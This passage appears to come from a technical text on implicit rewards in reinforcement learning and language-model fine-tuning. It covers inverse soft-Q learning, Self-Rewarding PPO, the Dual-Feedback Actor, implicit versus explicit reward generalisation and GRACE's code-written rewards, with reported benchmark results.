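Demonstrations can also train a Q-function directly, through *inverse soft-Q learning*. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a special case of it. Let Q be the language model's raw scores for the next token, and let V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the vocabulary. With γ = 1, inverse soft-Q learning maximises, for each demonstration,

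Σ [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ] − V(s₀)

The bracket is the implied reward of one token, and V(s₀) plays the part of log Z in the maximum-entropy model. Pairing each V with the Q-value from the same state, and setting V to zero at the end of the text, turns the expression into

Σ [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) ] = Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

This is the log-probability of the demonstration, which SFT maximises. The proof needs deterministic transitions, no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. Text generation satisfies the first condition, and the engineer can choose the other two.

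The same algebra gives a score for every token:

log π_SFT(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is a shaped reward, so it can't be used to tell which token really deserves the credit. Maximising it with a matching entropy bonus would only reproduce the SFT model. On its own it also favours short answers, because every token's log-probability is zero or negative. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, so a token's reward is positive if the second half of training made it more likely.

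They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the SFT models 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the checkpoint, the win rates ranged from 40% to 51%. In all 12 comparisons, giving the whole reward at the last token did worse than scoring each token.

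Self-Rewarding PPO, which Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, introduced, uses the pretrained model as the baseline:

reward = log π_SFT(y | x) − log π_pretrained(y | x)

It gives this reward once, at the end of the response. A per-token version caused problems with response length. PPO can use prompts that have no expert answer, so a small set of demonstrations can guide training on many more prompts.

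Both methods push the model further in the direction fine-tuning moved it. Suppose the pretrained model writes the apology 20% of the time and the SFT model 50%. If a KL penalty of weight 1 keeps the new policy near the SFT model, the best policy under Self-Rewarding PPO's reward writes it 80% of the time. This helps if fine-tuning moved the model the right way, but it also exaggerates any bad behavior the model learned from the demonstrations.

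For Mistral-7B, Self-Rewarding PPO raised the average score on four benchmarks from 30.0 to 32.4, while more epochs of SFT lowered it to 24.2. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%, which suggests that longer answers explain part of the gain. Llama-3-8B trained with Self-Rewarding PPO followed 41% of instructions correctly by the looser of two measures, against 28% with SFT and 31% with PPO using a public preference reward model. That reward model had different training data, so this isn't a controlled test of implicit against explicit rewards. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward generalises less well if the pretrained model is weak or the SFT model has overfitted.

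### One policy for rewards and preferences

The Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), from Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the policy itself to predict choices between two actions in the same state:

P(a ≻ b) = π(a | s)^α / (π(a | s)^α + π(b | s)^α)

With α = 1, a policy that keeps the cup level 90% of the time and tips it the other 10% predicts that people prefer the level cup 90% of the time. For whole runs, the formula uses the product of the action probabilities. Unlike DPO, the formula has no reference model.

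When the environment also supplies numerical rewards, DFA learns a Q-function from them and turns its values into comparisons. For each stored state, it compares the recorded action with the action from the most similar stored state and labels the one with the higher Q-value as preferred. The same loss can then be used for both these labels and people's answers.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the same policy as SAC if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to optimal Q-values. For human choices to meet this condition, people would have to judge an action by its long-term consequences, as in the regret model. The proof doesn't cover the software's own labels, because they always mark the action with the higher Q-value as preferred, however small the difference. Such labels push the policy towards being deterministic.

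With labels made from rewards, DFA matched or beat SAC on simulated robot tasks and learned more smoothly. With simulated preferences alone, it learned faster in a small grid world than PPO with a separate reward network. But each label in the grid world was the majority vote of 500 simulated annotators. If one run's return is 0.2 higher, a single annotator picks it 55% of the time, while the majority picks it about 99% of the time. The researchers report the same pattern with smaller panels. Neither experiment used human answers or combined rewards with separately collected preferences, so DFA's main claimed advantage remains untested.

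### Moving an implicit reward to a new environment

A reward computed from Q depends on values learned under the old dynamics. With γ = 0.9 in the earlier corridor example, the optimal Q-value of going left from S is 0.9 and the corridor's value is 1. The formula therefore gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is the step's true reward.

Then somebody blocks the left corridor. Going left now leaves the agent at S, whose old value is 0.9, so the formula gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09. An agent that keeps pushing against the barrier forever collects a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as it would get for walking to the goal through R, so it has no reason to take that route.

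An engineer could avoid this by computing the rewards on the old data and fitting a new network to them, but that brings back the separate reward network. A reward read from a policy alone is harder to fix, because it is an advantage, which already includes the old dynamics.

Text generation has fixed dynamics, but DPO's reward still changes if the reference model is replaced. Scoring a response requires keeping both the trained model and the reference model and calculating the probability of every token under each. The reward is also harder to inspect, because a high score may reflect an answer's content or just its wording.

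### Implicit and explicit rewards on new text

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same comparisons, using three language models and three datasets. On held-out data from the same source, the explicit reward was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

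The gap also affected training. Lin and colleagues took a DPO-trained model with a 2-billion-parameter base and used each reward to label its new responses for two more rounds of DPO. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* attributes the gap between explicit and implicit rewards to the implicit reward's greater dependence on wording. An explicit reward is computed from a vector that summarises the response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so making "Certainly" more likely as a first word can make "Yes" less likely, even though the two words have similar meanings.

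In the clearest test, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

The researchers also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Their task used routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward, although its language model couldn't produce any.

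On maths and code, implicit rewards trained on chat did as well as explicit rewards or better. This seems to conflict with the results of Lin and colleagues, but their new data was mostly chat and summaries, where a change of wording may matter more than a change of subject.

### Writing the reward as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, keep the reward separate but replace the network with a Python program. Their method learns from demonstrations as follows:

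1. A language model reads expert and random behaviour and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. Software scores each candidate with AIRL's discriminator loss.
3. The language model revises promising candidates after seeing states they scored badly, and the software keeps the best programs.
4. A policy trains on the best reward. In some experiments, its behaviour then becomes new negative data for another round.

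In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, GRACE used eight expert runs per task and GAIL used 2,000. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

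These results are a kind of relearning test, since GRACE finished each reward before training a policy on it. The comparison with GAIL is less fair, because GRACE's programs received a grid of object codes, while GAIL's network had to process images.

Readable code also makes a reward easier to repair. GRACE's first reward for opening two doors was accurate but left the agent stuck. The researchers then had the language model add intermediate rewards, and the agent learned the task. Across many tasks, the reward programs came to share functions, such as one for finding the agent's position.

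Code works less well when the state is a long list of numbers or an image. On a simulated humanoid, GRACE scored about 5,800 to 5,900, against 6,500 for both GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations. Each simulated robot task also took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

The search doesn't need gradients, so in principle it could score the same program on both demonstrations and comparisons, but Sapora and colleagues tested only demonstrations.

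### Which to choose

IPL is a reasonable choice for a robot with stored data, a fixed environment and little memory. DPO suits a team with a fixed set of comparisons and one language model to train. If a team has demonstrations but no comparisons, using the SFT-based rewards after fine-tuning takes little extra work, provided the demonstrations are good and someone monitors answer length. DFA is worth trying when a task already has a numerical reward and people can compare individual actions.

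A separate reward network is worth having if it will label new responses, train several policies or be reused on a different robot. If the state consists of a few quantities with clear meanings, a reward function written in code can do the same job and is easier to check.

A team that starts without a reward network should keep its comparisons and demonstrations so that it can train an explicit reward on them later, without extracting one from a policy.
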